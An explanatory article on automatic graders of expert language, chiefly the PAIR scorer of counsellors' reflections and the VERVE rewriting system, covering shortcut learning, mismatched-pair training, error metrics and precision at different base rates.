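# Automatic graders of expert language and their errors on fluent but wrong text

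## How a model is trained to grade expert language

Automatic graders of expert language are computer models that judge how well writing or speech meets the standard of a skilled practice, such as counselling, essay writing or mathematical proof. Teachers use them to give students feedback, and developers use them to compare chatbots or train new ones. Engineers train *learned* graders on examples that people have labelled, until the graders produce similar labels for new texts. *Prompted* graders are general large language models that are given written grading instructions, without any training on the grading task. Both kinds can give high marks to a text that sounds like an expert's but is incoherent, irrelevant or false.

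Counselling is a convenient first example because counsellors can show one of their main skills in a sentence or two, and they already had a written scheme for grading it.

### Reflective listening and its labels

Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that helps people change a habit, such as drinking or smoking, by drawing out their own reasons for change. It dates from the 1980s and works better than no treatment for alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*). Much of it is reflective listening. The counsellor answers with a *reflection*, a statement that restates what the client said or meant, and refrains from giving advice.

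The usual grading scheme is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) divides reflections into two types. A *simple reflection* adds little or no meaning to the client's words, while a *complex reflection* adds substantial meaning or emphasis. In one example, a client is fuming over a third speeding ticket in three months. "You're furious about this" counts as simple, and "This is the last straw for you" counts as complex. The difference can be small, and coders who cannot decide must choose "simple". If a counsellor states that the client is struggling to work out "what your mother really wants", that is a complex reflection, but the same words put as a question count as a question.

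Training a grader also requires bad examples. *PAIR* (Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a third label, *non-reflection*, for unsolicited advice or a question where a reflection would have been better. It ranks the labels from complex reflections at the top to non-reflections at the bottom.

MITI coders count reflections without judging how good each one is. They judge accuracy mainly through a separate empathy rating, from 1 to 5, for the whole conversation. A counsellor whose reflections often misread the client would get about a 2. A grader trained only on the counts therefore learns from labels that depend little on accuracy.

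Human coding is slow. *Primary care nurses' performance in motivational interviewing* reports that coders generally need more than 40 hours of initial training on an earlier version of the MITI before they agree well with one another. The two research assistants in *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion* trained for about 80 hours on an older and longer scheme, the Motivational Interviewing Skills Code, and then spent three times each recording's length coding it. *Rate My Therapist* (Xiao, Imel and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates of 85 to 120 minutes of work for every 20 minutes of conversation. Coders also quit, and those who stay drift from the standard, so the cost per session does not fall much with volume. Xiao and colleagues conclude that human coding will never become a routine check on ordinary practice.

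### Building a learned grader

Training a grader starts with labelled texts. For one early grader, Atkins, Steyvers and colleagues (2014, *Scaling up the evaluation of psychotherapy*) used transcripts of 148 sessions from five trials on drug and alcohol use, containing about 30,000 turns of talk. Three part-time human coders had labelled every complete thought in the transcripts, which took about nine months after the coders' three months of training.

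Next the builders choose a model and train it. Atkins and colleagues used a statistical model that learned which words and short phrases went with which label. The phrases it linked most strongly to reflections included "sounds like" and "it sounds like". Newer graders often start from a network such as RoBERTa, a language model that has already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text. In each small step of training, the network produces outputs for a batch of examples, a formula called the loss measures how far those outputs are from the labels, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the loss.

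The loss depends on the kind of output the builders want. A *classifier* picks one of the labels. A *regressor* outputs a number: Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language Models for Assessing Counselor Reflections*, trained one by setting complex reflections at 1, simple reflections at 0.5 and non-reflections at 0, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the target. A *ranker* learns from comparisons. Training presents a better and a worse response, and the loss adds a penalty unless the better one outscores the worse by a set margin *m*:

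penalty = max(0, *m* − (score of better − score of worse))

With a margin of 0.3 and scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.2, and it falls to zero once the gap between the scores reaches 0.3. The advantage of a ranker is that people only have to judge which of two responses is better, not whether a response deserves 0.7 or 0.8.

The output then becomes a *style score*, a number for how closely a text resembles the target kind of expert language. Xiao and colleagues built theirs in a way that makes the idea unusually plain. They fitted one model to counsellors' wording in sessions that human raters had scored high on empathy, and another to the wording in low-scoring sessions. The score of an utterance *u* was

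P_high(*u*) / (P_high(*u*) + P_low(*u*)),

where P_high(*u*) is the probability of those words under the high-empathy model and P_low(*u*) their probability under the low-empathy model. If the words are nine times as probable under the high-empathy model, the utterance scores 0.9. The grader averaged these scores over a session and combined the results for single words, pairs and triples. Nothing in the formula refers to what the client said.

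Finally, the builders test the grader on *held-out* examples, which they did not use in training. Atkins and colleagues divided their sessions into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Xiao and colleagues held back all the sessions of one counsellor at a time, so that the grader could not rely on having learned that person's habits of speech. Its scores still correlated at 0.65 with the human empathy ratings. These tests reveal whether a grader has merely memorised its training examples. But the test sessions still come from the same trials as the training sessions, with the same kinds of conversation and the same coding scheme.

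### Why style can be enough

A learned grader picks up whatever separates its good examples from its bad ones, and nothing in the training procedure specifies which difference its builders intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule a *shortcut* if it works on the training data and on tests from the same source but fails on other data. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the stars and moons swapped corners, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position instead of shape. They also describe a detector of pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital,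 for instance from a metal token on the scan, and relied on how common pneumonia was there.

The same thing can happen with reflections. Suppose every good example has reflective style and fits what the client said, and every bad example is advice or a question. The rule "accept whatever has reflective style" then sorts the examples perfectly, and so does the rule "accept whatever has reflective style and fits the client". The two rules agree on every training and held-out example, so they get the same training loss and the same test score. The style rule is probably also easier to learn, since it needs only the response, whereas judging fit means comparing it with what the client said. More examples of the same kind would not distinguish the two rules. Geirhos and colleagues observe that even very large datasets usually contain plenty of shortcuts.

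Counselling graders have shown the problem in practice. The model of Atkins and colleagues did not use the order of turns, so the client's last remark could not affect the label. It classed the broken-off turn "Okay so it sounds like drinking is kind of like a" as a complex reflection, but human coders had marked it as a simple one. The first grader that Min and colleagues trained received the client's statement as input but tended to ignore it, so they added *mismatched pairs* to the training data. These were good responses attached to the wrong client statement and labelled as bad, which provided some bad examples with good style.

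### One client, four responses

A human reader takes in four qualities of a response together, but a response can have some of them and lack others. *Fluency* is whether the sentences are grammatical and natural. *Style* is whether they resemble the target kind of expert language. *Coherence* is whether the response makes sense and fits what came before it. *Factual correctness* is whether its statements are true, about the world or about the client. One client statement in Min and colleagues' data begins "My mother died of breast cancer" and continues "so I know I'm going to die of it too." The responses below are invented examples.

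| Response | Fluent | Reflective style | Coherent | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sound reflection:** "Losing her that way has left you certain the same thing is waiting for you." | yes | yes | yes | yes, as an account of the client |
| **Reflection meant for another client:** "It sounds like smoking is the one part of the day that belongs to you." | yes | yes | no | no basis in what the client said |
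| **Contradiction:** "It sounds like your mother's recovery has made you hopeful about your own chances." | yes | yes | on the topic, but conflicts with the statement | no |
| **Plain advice:** "A genetic test can show whether you inherited a higher risk. Ask your doctor about one." | yes | no | yes | yes |

A grader that has learned only style would accept everything in the table except the advice. The advice does deserve a low mark as a reflection, but the responses about smoking and the mother's recovery deserve one at least as much, and a counsellor who gave either would probably lose the client's trust. Mismatched pairs should help a grader reject the smoking response, because its topic doesn't match the client's. The recovery response is harder to catch because it mentions the mother and bears on the client's fear, so a grader that has learned to look for a shared topic might well accept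 it.

Factual correctness also has a particular meaning in counselling, where the relevant facts are what the client said and felt, not medical facts. The client's reasoning is mistaken, because a mother's breast cancer can raise her child's risk without making the disease certain. A sound reflection may still restate the belief as the client's own.

### Counting a grader's errors

A *false positive* is a bad text that the grader accepts as good. The table illustrates the related measures with real counts from the journal study by Min and colleagues, in which graduate students practised reflections in a counselling course and an instructor labelled their responses. It merges simple and complex reflections into one class and treats a score of 0.3 or more as acceptance, the cut-off the study used between non-reflections and the rest.

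| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor: reflection | 2,880 | 40 | 2,920 |
| Instructor: non-reflection | 25 | 54 | 79 |
| Total | 2,905 | 94 | 2,999 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of bad texts that the grader accepts, here 25 out of 79, or 32%. *Precision* is the share of accepted texts that are good, here 2,880 out of 2,905, or 99%. Precision is high because nearly everything the students wrote was a reflection. In a class that wrote as many non-reflections as reflections, a grader with the same error rates would have a precision of about 76%.

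The false-positive rate also depends on the cut-off. Min and colleagues describe the rate as low, which is true if only the top label counts as acceptance. At that cut-off, 0.7, the grader accepts just one non-reflection, but it rejects 547 reflections instead of 40. The rate also applies only to the kind of bad text in the sample, which came from students doing coursework in earnest. They presumably had little reason to submit a fluent reflection meant for somebody else.

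*Correlation* measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. The common Pearson version measures how well a straight line fits the relation, and the Spearman version compares only the order. In the student data, the Pearson correlation was 0.78 and the Spearman correlation was 0.58. A correlation does not show whether a grader is too generous, since adding 0.2 to every score leaves it unchanged. It also does not show whether the disagreements are small and scattered or large and confined to one kind of text.

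*Kappa* measures agreement on labels beyond what chance would give:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, grader and instructor agree on 2,934 of 2,999 responses, or 97.8%. Given how often each assigns the label "reflection", they would agree on 94.4% by chance, so kappa is about 0.61. A grader that labeled every response "reflection" without reading it would reach 97.4% agreement and a kappa of zero.

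Percent agreement and kappa differ most when a label is rare. In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention* (Cardozo, Brown and colleagues, 2026), two trained people coded 72 messages. They agreed on simple reflections 93.1% of the time, but kappa was only 0.25. One coder used the label four times and the other three times, and these figures imply that they applied it to the same message only once. With so few cases, the kappa estimate is very rough. By the paper's convention, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

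### Reliability and validity

A grader and a person can agree even if neither is measuring the right thing. Measurement researchers therefore distinguish *reliability*, the consistency of scores across raters or occasions, from *validity*, whether the scores measure what they are meant to measure. In *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, the researchers dropped the MITI's five whole-session ratings because their raters agreed too little, which is a failure of reliability. As evidence of validity, they cited earlier findings that MITI scores correlate with outcomes in the expected way. *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* describes the MITI as reliable and as having discriminant validity, meaning that its scores differ between groups whose skill should differ, such as beginners and people who have finished training.

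A program that always gives the same text the same score is perfectly consistent with itself, even if it relies on a shortcut. Errors in the human labels limit its measured agreement with human raters. Atkins and colleagues measured agreement on the share of a counsellor's reflections that were complex, using a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.52 among the human coders and 0.10 between the model and the human coders, because the model could identify reflections in general but often confused simple ones with complex ones.

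The MITI manual suggests that a counsellor is "fair" when 40% of reflections are complex and "good" at 50%. Moyers and colleagues say that these thresholds rest on expert opinion and lack validity data, and *From Persuasion to Partnership* repeats the caution. Jha and colleagues had language models write new counsellor turns for 34 real sessions. About 96% of the models' reflections were complex, against 39% for the addiction psychiatrist who had held the sessions, which is just short of "fair". The psychiatrist's typical turn was 7 words long, while the models' typical turns ran from 27 to 46 words, which leaves more room for added meaning. The clients' lines stayed as recorded, so no client responded to the models, and the comparison cannot show which counsellor would have done more to help anyone stop drinking.

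## PAIR: scoring counsellors' reflective listening

PAIR is a learned grader that takes one client statement and one counsellor's response and outputs a style score between 0 and 1. Min and colleagues built it at the University of Michigan to give trainee counsellors immediate feedback, and published it in 2022. Their longer journal article, published in July 2026, covers the same model and classroom trial. It adds five robustness tests and a comparison in which GPT-3.5 and two other prompted graders agreed with the labels less closely than PAIR did.

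PAIR stands for Prompt-Aware margIn Ranking, where the "prompt" is the client's statement. The first version's scores tended not to depend on that statement, and the case is interesting mostly for how far the mismatched pairs fixed this.

### Eight responses to each client

The training data start with 318 client statements from the teaching materials of a graduate course, on subjects such as diabetes, weight, smoking, vaccination and alcohol. Two people with expertise in motivational interviewing each took half of the statements and wrote two complex reflections, one simple reflection and two non-reflections for every statement. Min and colleagues suspected that experts would struggle to write like beginners, so they also paid lay workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write three more responses per statement. They asked these workers to give advice,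 because trainees often do so when they should reflect. Each statement therefore has eight responses, five of them bad, for a total of 2,544.

For the client whose mother died of breast cancer, one complex reflection ends "You're worried you may die the same way she did." The simple reflection is "You believe you will die from breast cancer, just like your mom." One expert non-reflection is the question "Are you giving up?", and a lay worker's response includes "Remember, you are not your mother." All four respond to this particular client, and the last two are bad because they question or advise. By design, the set contains no response that has the style of a reflection but the wrong content.

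The labels come from very few people. A response is labelled a complex reflection if its writer meant it as one, without a second person confirming the label. The two experts worked on different statements, so a kappa for their agreement can't be computed.

PAIR might also use length as a shortcut. Complex reflections average 31 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 14 for simple reflections, 20 for the experts' non-reflections and 26 for the lay workers'. Min and colleagues plotted PAIR's scores against length and found only a slight positive relation. This is some evidence against the shortcut, but it isn't conclusive, because simple reflections are the shortest on average and should rank in the middle. A scorer could therefore use length to tell simple reflections from complex ones and still show little linear relation between score and length overall.

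The scorer is a RoBERTa network whose earlier training included mental-health posts from Reddit. It reads the client statement and the response as one continuous text, which lets it relate any word of the response to any word of the statement. A final step maps the output to the range from 0 to 1. For training, the researchers arranged each statement's eight responses into every possible group of one complex reflection, one simple reflection and two non-reflections. Each statement yields 20 such groups (two choices of complex reflection times ten possible pairs of non-reflections). The network trained on a single graphics card and passed through the groups twice. The researchers kept 20% of the data for testing, or about 64 client statements.

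### Two ranking losses

PAIR is a ranker. Its first loss applies the margin penalty to three comparisons at once. Write *s*(*p*, *r*) for the score of response *r* to client statement *p*, and μ for the margin:

L_gap = max(0, μ − [*s*(*p*, complex) − *s*(*p*, simple)])
 + max(0, μ − [*s*(*p*, simple) − *s*(*p*, non)])
 + max(0, 2μ − [*s*(*p*, complex) − *s*(*p*, non)])

A complex reflection has to outscore a simple one by at least μ, and a simple one has to outscore a non-reflection by the same margin. A complex reflection has to outscore a non-reflection by at least 2μ, because they are two levels apart.

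Suppose the margin is 0.3, and the scorer gives the complex reflection 0.8, the simple one 0.6 and the non-reflection 0.1. The complex reflection leads the simple one by only 0.2, which is 0.1 short of the margin, so this pair adds 0.1 to L_gap. The simple and complex reflections lead the non-reflection by 0.5 and 0.7, so those pairs add nothing, and L_gap is 0.1.

All three comparisons involve the same client statement, so a network can reduce L_gap to zero by scoring only the response, provided that reflections look different from advice and questions. In preliminary experiments by Min and colleagues, the network tended to do this.

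To make the mismatched pairs, they drew complex and simple reflections from each training batch and attached them to other clients' statements. A second loss adds a penalty unless the client's own reflections outscore the borrowed ones:

L_prompt = max(0, 2μ − [*s*(*p*, complex) − *s*(*p*, borrowed complex)])
 + max(0, μ − [*s*(*p*, simple) − *s*(*p*, borrowed simple)])

The total loss is L_gap + L_prompt. In the example, suppose the scorer gives the borrowed complex reflection 0.75 and the borrowed simple one 0.55, each 0.05 below the client's own reflection of the same type. The first comparison adds 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 to L_prompt and the second adds 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25. L_prompt is therefore 0.8 of a total loss of 0.9, so nearly all the loss comes from the mismatched pairs. If training lowers the borrowed reflections' scores to 0.2 and 0.3, L_prompt falls to zero.

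A scorer that looks only at the response cannot achieve this, because the same reflections serve as good examples with their own clients and as bad examples with other clients. Each reflection gets the same score in both roles, so on average a client's own reflections score no higher than mismatched ones. The average penalty is then at least 2μ for complex reflections and μ for simple ones, which totals 0.9 when the margin μ is 0.3. A scorer can get below that total only by using the client statement.

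### What the repair gained and cost

Min and colleagues measured the effect of the mismatched pairs by training PAIR with and without them, a comparison called an *ablation*. They tested both versions on the held-out responses, first as written and then with mismatched responses added and labelled as non-reflections. The table gives the Pearson correlation between scores and labels.

| Training | Test without mismatched responses | Test with mismatched responses |
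|---|---|---|
| Without mismatched pairs | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| With mismatched pairs | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The version trained without mismatched pairs has a correlation of 0.87 on the ordinary test, compared with 0.72 for the version trained with them, so anyone who ran only that test would have chosen the first. But when some of the bad responses are good reflections that don't fit the conversation, the first version's correlation drops to 0.51, while the second's is 0.74. Min and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between scoring reflections and detecting incoherence. Training with mismatched pairs causes a larger drop in recall@1, the share of cases in which the scorer's top-ranked response is a complex reflection, from 93% to 64%.

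Adding mismatched pairs to the training data had the same effect on an ordinary regressor and an ordinary classifier built on the same network. On the test with mismatched responses, the regressor's correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.69 and the classifier's from 0.49 to 0.69. On the test without them, both correlations fell by about 0.1. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the mismatched pairs and not from PAIR's ranking losses, which add about 0.05 on the test with mismatched responses. On the test without them, PAIR has the lowest correlation of the three graders trained with mismatched pairs.

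For every model, the reported recall@1 is identical to four decimal places with and without mismatched responses in the test, which is hard to believe. Min and colleagues take this to mean that all the models can still pick out the best response, but it is more likely that the recall calculation left out the mismatched responses. A scorer that tends to ignore the client should sometimes rank a complex reflection from another conversation first, which would lower its recall.

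It is unclear why the repair hurts the scorer's performance so much. Some of the mismatched pairs may be good responses labelled as bad. For example, a complex reflection in the project's recordings of real counselling includes the line "It's really a big part of your life", which would suit almost anyone who smokes or drinks. Such accidental fits may be fairly common in a set of 318 statements about a handful of health habits, and each one trains the scorer to mark down a sound reflection. About 250 training statements may also be too few to teach a network how a response should relate to a client, which is harder to learn than what a reflection looks like.

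### Off the topic, or wrong on the topic

A random mismatch usually pairs a client's statement with a response about a different subject, so a network can score such pairs low just by checking whether the two texts share a subject. A reflection that says the mother recovered, when she died, would pass that check. L_prompt does not compare true and false reflections on the same subject, so it does not train the network to score them differently.

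Min and colleagues did not test PAIR on such responses, but research on everyday conversation offers a close parallel. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a dataset in which people wrote suitable replies to about 19,000 short conversations. For about 11,000 of these, people also wrote unsuitable replies that borrow words from the conversation. One such reply to an exchange about push-ups is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

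Sai and colleagues then trained a grader whose only bad examples were random replies, like PAIR's mismatched pairs. It separated suitable replies from random ones with 88% accuracy, but its accuracy against the word-borrowing replies was 67%, where guessing would give 50%. An earlier stage of training on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges, also with random replies as the bad examples, had raised accuracy from 73% to 84% on random replies but only from 58% to 60% on word-borrowing ones. Adding the hand-written word-borrowing replies to the training data raised accuracy on replies of that kind to 93%, with no loss on random replies.

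Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, found a smaller drop with the same conversations, from 89% to 78%. They also sorted the mistakes by type and found that the grader trained on random replies mostly misjudged replies that did not follow from the previous remark or that contained contradictory or extraneous details. A reflection that misstates what happened to the client's mother counts as contradictory.

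Gupta and colleagues tried to produce harder bad examples without paying people to write them. In one method, they blanked out words in a suitable text, then had a language model fill the gaps after giving it a different conversation as input. Training on the results raised accuracy on the hand-written bad replies to 87%. Training on examples made with simple rules, such as swapping names and numbers or inserting a negation, left it at 77%. Yet the rule-based examples improved the grader's correlation with human ratings of chatbots' replies, perhaps because chatbots of that period often made such factual errors. The bad examples have to resemble the errors in the text being graded. For PAIR, they would presumably need to be reflections that misreport the client, which somebody could make by editing its existing reflections.

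These experiments concern small talk rather than counselling, and many of the word-borrowing replies are more absurd than anything a trainee would write. But the graders are about the same size and generation as PAIR's and were trained on the same kind of mismatched examples.

Larger networks can have the same weakness. A *reward model* is a learned grader that scores a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. It usually learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one of which people preferred. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that because both answers are on topic, the reward model can learn to rank them without using the question. If the preferred answer is longer in 80% of pairs, always picking the longer answer gives 80% accuracy. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested a published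 reward model by replacing each question with random others from the data. The score gaps between the paired answers stayed centred on their original values, which suggests that the question had little effect.

Liu and colleagues' repair resembles PAIR's. They added answers to other questions as losing examples, and labelled two answers as tied if neither belonged to the question. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, so this repair did not reduce accuracy on ordinary examples. The tie rule, which PAIR's loss functions lack, may have helped by training the model to ignore style when both answers are irrelevant.

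A more recent method measures directly how well an answer fits its question. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a small decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the question from the answer, and treated a large reconstruction error as a sign of poor fit. When they rewrote good answers in a different style, the decoder rated the original as the better fit in 87.7% of cases. But it distinguished the answers people preferred from those they rejected no better than chance. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence that their measure adds something new to human preferences. It also means that one answer can be clearly worse than another and still fit the question about equally well.

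### Five robustness tests

Before putting PAIR in front of students, Min and colleagues checked how it handled unusual input. The journal article describes five tests.

| Expected behaviour | Samples | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Long non-reflections score low | 4,225 | 0.02 |
| A stock phrase such as "it sounds like" scores low on its own | 36 | 0.07 |
| A non-reflection still scores low after a stock reflective phrase | 315 | 0.03 |
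| A paraphrase scores about the same as the original reflection | 495 | 0.11 |
| Typos, contractions and punctuation errors hardly change the score | 422 | 0.16 |

The exact meaning of the error rates is uncertain. No whole number of failures out of 36 rounds to 0.07, so at least that figure may be an average. Taken at face value, the rates are low. The tests with stock phrases are informative because a crude grader would accept "It sounds like" followed by a piece of advice, and PAIR mostly does not. PAIR does worst on typing errors, which matter in a tool that students type into.

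The tests of PAIR support a narrower claim than Min and colleagues' conclusion that it is good at telling genuine reflections from language that merely sounds reflective. Three of the tests use text that is not a reflection at all, with or without a reflective opening. The other two use good reflections and change the wording or the spelling. Min and colleagues chose to focus on the counsellor's response, so no test changes how the response relates to the client, and none includes a well-formed reflection with wrong content. If the automatic paraphraser altered a fact and PAIR's score stayed the same, the paraphrase test would even count that as a success.

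The missing test would take little work, because the data already contain 636 complex reflections with their client statements. A researcher could change one fact in each reflection, such as saying that the client is relieved instead of worried or that the mother survives, and count how often the score falls below the cut-off. The group acknowledged the problem of wrong responses only later, in work on a system that rewrites what counsellors say.

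The journal article also compares PAIR's scores with those of another group's automatic empathy grader, designed for online mental-health support. PAIR's reflection scores correlate at −0.14 with the grader's measure of sympathy and at −0.36 with its measure of probing questions. The human labels show almost the same correlations, −0.15 and −0.33. PAIR has therefore picked up a real distinction in motivational interviewing, where a warm remark or an interested question is not a reflection. The grader's third measure is how far a response conveys an understanding of the person's experience. Its correlation with PAIR's scores is 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the human labels again give almost the same result. The empathy grader was trained on Reddit posts, so it may work poorly on counselling. Either way, the comparison provides no evidence that PAIR gives higher scores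 to accurate responses.

### Thirty students and one instructor

The classroom trial took place in January and February 2022, in a graduate course on motivational interviewing that one of the researchers taught. Thirty students completed three assignments with about 20 client statements each. They typed a reflection on each statement, and the website returned a score and two expert reflections for comparison. Students received credit for completing the work, regardless of their scores.

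An instructor who could see the client statements then labelled 2,999 responses. If each student had answered each statement once, there would have been only about 1,800, so students may have submitted several versions of some answers. If so, they may have written some of the later versions after seeing PAIR's feedback. Min and colleagues labelled PAIR scores of 0.7 and above as complex reflections, 0.3 to 0.7 as simple reflections and anything lower as non-reflections.

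| Instructor's label | PAIR: complex | PAIR: simple | PAIR: non-reflection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex reflection | 2,341 | 183 | 14 | 2,538 |
| Simple reflection | 32 | 324 | 26 | 382 |
| Non-reflection | 1 | 24 | 54 | 79 |
| Total | 2,374 | 531 | 94 | 2,999 |

PAIR and the instructor agree on 2,719 responses, or 91%, but a program that called every response a complex reflection would have reached 85%. PAIR correctly scores 92% of complex reflections, 85% of simple reflections and 68% of non-reflections. The low scores it gave to responses it classed as non-reflections probably mattered most to the students. The instructor classed 40 of those 94 responses, or 43%, as reflections.

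The instructor's labels are uncertain. The 2022 paper describes this person as a "student instructor", and nobody else labelled the same responses, so the trial has no measure of agreement between humans to compare with PAIR's. Even trained coders, like those in the trials that Atkins and colleagues used, find it hard to separate simple and complex reflections. Another instructor might have moved many responses between the top two rows.

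There was also no label for a false reflection. If a student wrote a fluent response that got the client's situation wrong, the instructor had to label it complex, simple or a non-reflection, and the table does not show which. The classroom results therefore do not show how PAIR scores such responses, even if the data include a few.

### Precision where good responses are rarer

At a cut-off of 0.3, PAIR had a false-positive rate of 32% in the classroom. Its precision was still 99% because 97% of the responses were reflections.

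To see what would happen with other writers, let *g* be the share of responses that are good. Let *a* be the share of good responses that the grader accepts, and *f* the false-positive rate. Then

precision = *g* × *a* / (*g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *f*)

In the classroom, *a* was 2,880 out of 2,920, or 98.6%, and *f* was 31.6%. The table keeps both rates fixed and varies only the share of good responses.

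| Good responses per 1,000 | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 974 (as in the classroom) | 960 | 8 | 99% |
| 500 | 493 | 158 | 76% |
| 200 | 197 | 253 | 44% |

If only a fifth of the responses are good, most of what PAIR accepts is bad, even though the scorer itself is unchanged. The 99% figure comes from a class of graduate students who already wrote reflections nearly all the time, so it should not be expected for complete beginners or a weak chatbot.

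The lower figures are approximate because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 79 responses. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 22% to 43%, assuming, generously, that the responses are independent. If a fifth of responses were good, that range would put precision between roughly 37% and 52%.

A different source would probably also change the error rates. If it produced mostly blunt advice, which PAIR recognises easily, precision would be higher than in the table. But it might produce fluent reflections with wrong content. PAIR's false-positive rate on those is unknown, and its training gives little reason to expect a low one.

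### Which error harms trainees more

Min and colleagues consider PAIR's low false-positive rate well suited to a course that encourages reflective listening. The rate is low only at the cut-off of 0.7, where PAIR accepts 33 (7%) of the 461 responses that the instructor did not label as complex reflections.

The journal article's example of a false positive suggests that the relevant cut-off is 0.3, because the response scored 0.41, which is too low to count as complex. The client has asked how to cook red beans and rice without sausage, which is too salty. The student answers that the client is angry at losing something enjoyable and does not yet know how to handle "that loss of freedom". Min and colleagues object that this fails to explore deeper feelings or alternative solutions. But the answer names a feeling the client has not stated, as a complex reflection does, and reflecting does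 not involve offering solutions. If anything, PAIR's score looks too low. Some of the 25 false positives may therefore be the instructor's errors rather than PAIR's, though one example cannot show how many.

According to the article, experts in motivational interviewing think false negatives do more harm in training than false positives. The stated reason is that false negatives "may inadvertently reinforce inadequate counseling responses". But a false negative is a good response that scores low, which may discourage a student from doing something right. A poor response is reinforced when it scores high, which is a false positive, so the stated reason supports the view that false positives do more harm.

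A better argument for the experts' view is that false negatives were more common in this class, 40 against 25, and made up a large part of all the low scores. Several students said the tool helped them build confidence, which undeserved low scores could undo. But every score came with two expert reflections, and students with low scores had more reason than those with high scores to compare these with their own answers. They might then have noticed that PAIR was wrong.

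The trial did not measure whether anyone's reflections improved, so it cannot settle the matter. It recorded agreement with the instructor and the students' opinions of the system, which were favourable on average. The experts may well be right to worry more about discouragement in a group like this one. That priority would be wrong for weaker writers, because wrong acceptances would far outnumber wrong rejections. At the classroom error rates, if 200 of 1,000 responses were good, PAIR would wrongly reject about three of them and wrongly accept about 253 of the other 800.

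## VERVE: a rewriting system judged by the scorer, lay raters and experts

PAIR scores trainee counsellors' responses, but a score does not show them which part of a response to change. Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2023) therefore built VERVE, a system that rewrites a trainee's response as a reflection and is designed to keep some of its content. VERVE uses PAIR while rewriting, and the researchers then used PAIR to measure how much the rewriting had helped. They reported that PAIR often gives high scores to incoherent or factually wrong responses, so they also used human raters.

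### Masking and refilling

The simplest way to train a rewriting system is to show it many poor texts, each with its correction. No such pairs existed for reflections, and experts charge a lot to write them. PAIR's data contain good and bad responses to the same client, but the good ones are not corrections of the bad ones. VERVE avoids the need for such pairs by blanking out the words that make a response unreflective and filling the gaps with new ones.

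To find those words, Min and colleagues trained a classifier to sort responses into complex reflections, simple reflections and non-reflections, which it does with about 83% accuracy. Networks of this kind compute *attention* weights, which control how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. VERVE takes these weights from the classifier's second-to-last layer and blanks out word *i* of the response if

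*A*ᵢ ≥ *C* × *Ā*,

where *A*ᵢ is the word's weight, *Ā* is the average weight in the response and *C* is a setting that starts at 1. The assumption is that the words with the most attention are the ones that earned the response its low label.

A second network receives the client statement and the response with its gaps, and writes a complete response. The researchers trained it only on good reflections, by blanking out words and having it restore them.

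The words left around the gaps can lead the network to produce the same kind of sentence as the original. For example, "What do you know about yourself?" becomes "___ do you ___ about yourself ___", and the remaining "do you" makes another question likely. The researchers therefore used a program to paraphrase each training reflection, picked the paraphrase whose wording differed most from the reflection, blanked out words in that paraphrase, and trained the network to produce the original reflection from it. This teaches the network to change the words around the gaps.

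VERVE also adjusts how many words it blanks out, because blanking out too few leaves the advice or question in place and blanking out too many discards what the trainee wrote. It scores its first rewrite with PAIR. If the score has risen by 0.2 or less, VERVE lowers *C* by 0.1, which blanks out more words, and tries again, up to five times.

In one published example of how this can go wrong, a client reports that her mother forbids eating after dinner, at about 5 pm, because the food goes to your thighs. The counsellor's poor response is "Has that been your experience when you've gained weight in the past?" VERVE's rewrite begins "You've gained weight in the past" and adds that the client is concerned that eating after dinner may be one of the reasons. The client mentioned no weight gain. The counsellor's question assumed it, and the rewrite states it as fact. A complex reflection may guess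 at an unspoken feeling, as the expert's version does by naming frustration. But a past weight gain is an event, and the client would know at once that the counsellor had made it up.

### Gains on the scorer's own scale

Min and colleagues tested VERVE on held-out PAIR data and on 450 non-reflections from AnnoMI, a set of transcribed demonstration sessions that they did not use for training. They compared it with two earlier rewriting methods, DRG (Delete, Retrieve, Generate) and TG (Tag and Generate), which they rebuilt on the same kind of network. The table gives the average rise in PAIR score, in hundredths of its 0-to-1 scale, and the share of the original response's key phrases that the rewrite keeps.

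| System | Rise, PAIR data | Rise, AnnoMI | Key phrases kept, PAIR data | Key phrases kept, AnnoMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERVE | 79.9 | 74.7 | 44% | 34% |
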